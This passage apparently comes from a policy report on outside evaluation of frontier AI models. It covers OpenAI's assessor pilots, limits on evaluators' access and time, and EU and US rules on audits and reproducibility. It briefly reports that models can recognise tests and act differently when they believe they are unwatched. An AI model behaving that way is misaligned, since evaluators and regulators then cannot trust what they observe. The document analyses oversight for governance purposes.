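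That rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also weakens interviews as evidence. If an engineer said that managers ignored a warning and no document mentioned it, Apollo would have to leave the claim out of its report unless OpenAI confirmed it.

Critics objected mainly to the limits on talking to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to speak to employees. If someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects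 the relationships to deepen.

By the AVERI report's standards, these pilots fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. They go beyond testing through an API by including internal documents and unreleased models, but each covers only part of the company, and OpenAI decides which part.

### Access or repeatability

Limited access hinders outside study more than poor repeatability does. Even if OpenAI made its models deterministic and logged every seed, Transluce would still need permission to examine another model, Apollo would still have to go through OpenAI to speak to an unapproved engineer, and neither could read OpenAI's Slack messages.

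Many evaluators also have too little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit, got four business days to test the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its release, though OpenAI had agreed to five. AEF-1, the disclosure standard SecureBio uses, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

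Transluce will read transcripts that OpenAI supplies, and it has no independent way to tell whether someone has edited them. Repeatability would help with this narrower problem. If OpenAI had committed to the transcripts when the model generated them, Transluce could replay a random sample and check the text, but only if OpenAI also let it use the weights.

Models can recognise tests, and neither access to a model nor exact replay solves this problem. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Records of ordinary work are better evidence because the model had less reason to think it was being tested. Apollo plans to examine some of OpenAI's records, but again only with the company's permission.

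The evidence therefore suggests that lack of access is currently the main limit on outside study. But most of this evidence comes from evaluators' complaints, and people complain about the obstacle they meet first. Auditors with full access might soon also want exact replay, especially if they suspected fraud.

### What the law demands

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. The European Union has imposed some. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the law, or when the office is investigating a Europe-wide risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 it has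 been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act also requires developers to document how they designed, trained and tested their models. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them with standard methods and document their attempts to make the models misbehave. A developer can meet these requirements without saving any random seeds. The AI Office could ask for detailed training logs, but it would get them only if the developer had kept them.

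The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, contains a reproducibility criterion for evaluations. Repeating an evaluation with the same data, code, methods and conditions should give consistent results, so that others can check them. A developer can support this by letting a third party repeat the evaluation, or by giving the AI Office the test data, the code and a description of the computing environment. Statistical reproducibility appears to be enough, because "consistent" results do not have to be bit-for-bit identical.

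The Code also commits its signatories to using independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. This commitment goes beyond the AI Act itself, which, as NPR notes, doesn't require outside evaluation.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. They have to describe how they use outside evaluators, but the act doesn't require an audit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both this act and the European Code.

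Two California bills of 2025 dealt with AI auditors. Under an early version of SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving developers broad legal protection in return for shallow audits, which they think would leave almost everyone worse off. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill specified how developers' models should compute.

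NPR reported around the start of October that no law required outside evaluations. Illinois's SB 315 appears to be an exception, but a legal requirement to admit an auditor doesn't by itself make a model's computations repeatable.

At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary pledge. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of fulfilling the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

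| Rule | What the developer has to record or show | What others should be able to repeat | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents on design, training and testing, and access to the model on demand | Nothing specific | Binding, with fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluation methods, results and evidence of their quality | Evaluations, with consistent results | Voluntary |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A public safety framework, reports on new models, and notices of serious incidents | Nothing specific | Binding |
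| White House accord | Its safety practices, to an outside assessor | Nothing specific | Voluntary |

None of these four rules requires determinism, single-threaded execution or full observability, so a developer can comply with all four without being able to replay even one training step. The strict requirements that supporters and opponents argue about are still proposals.

Courts may obtain more evidence than assessors in some cases. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". In such a lawsuit, the state's lawyers can usually question employees under oath without first asking the company which ones they may talk to. They can also usually demand internal messages and other records, but only if someone kept them.
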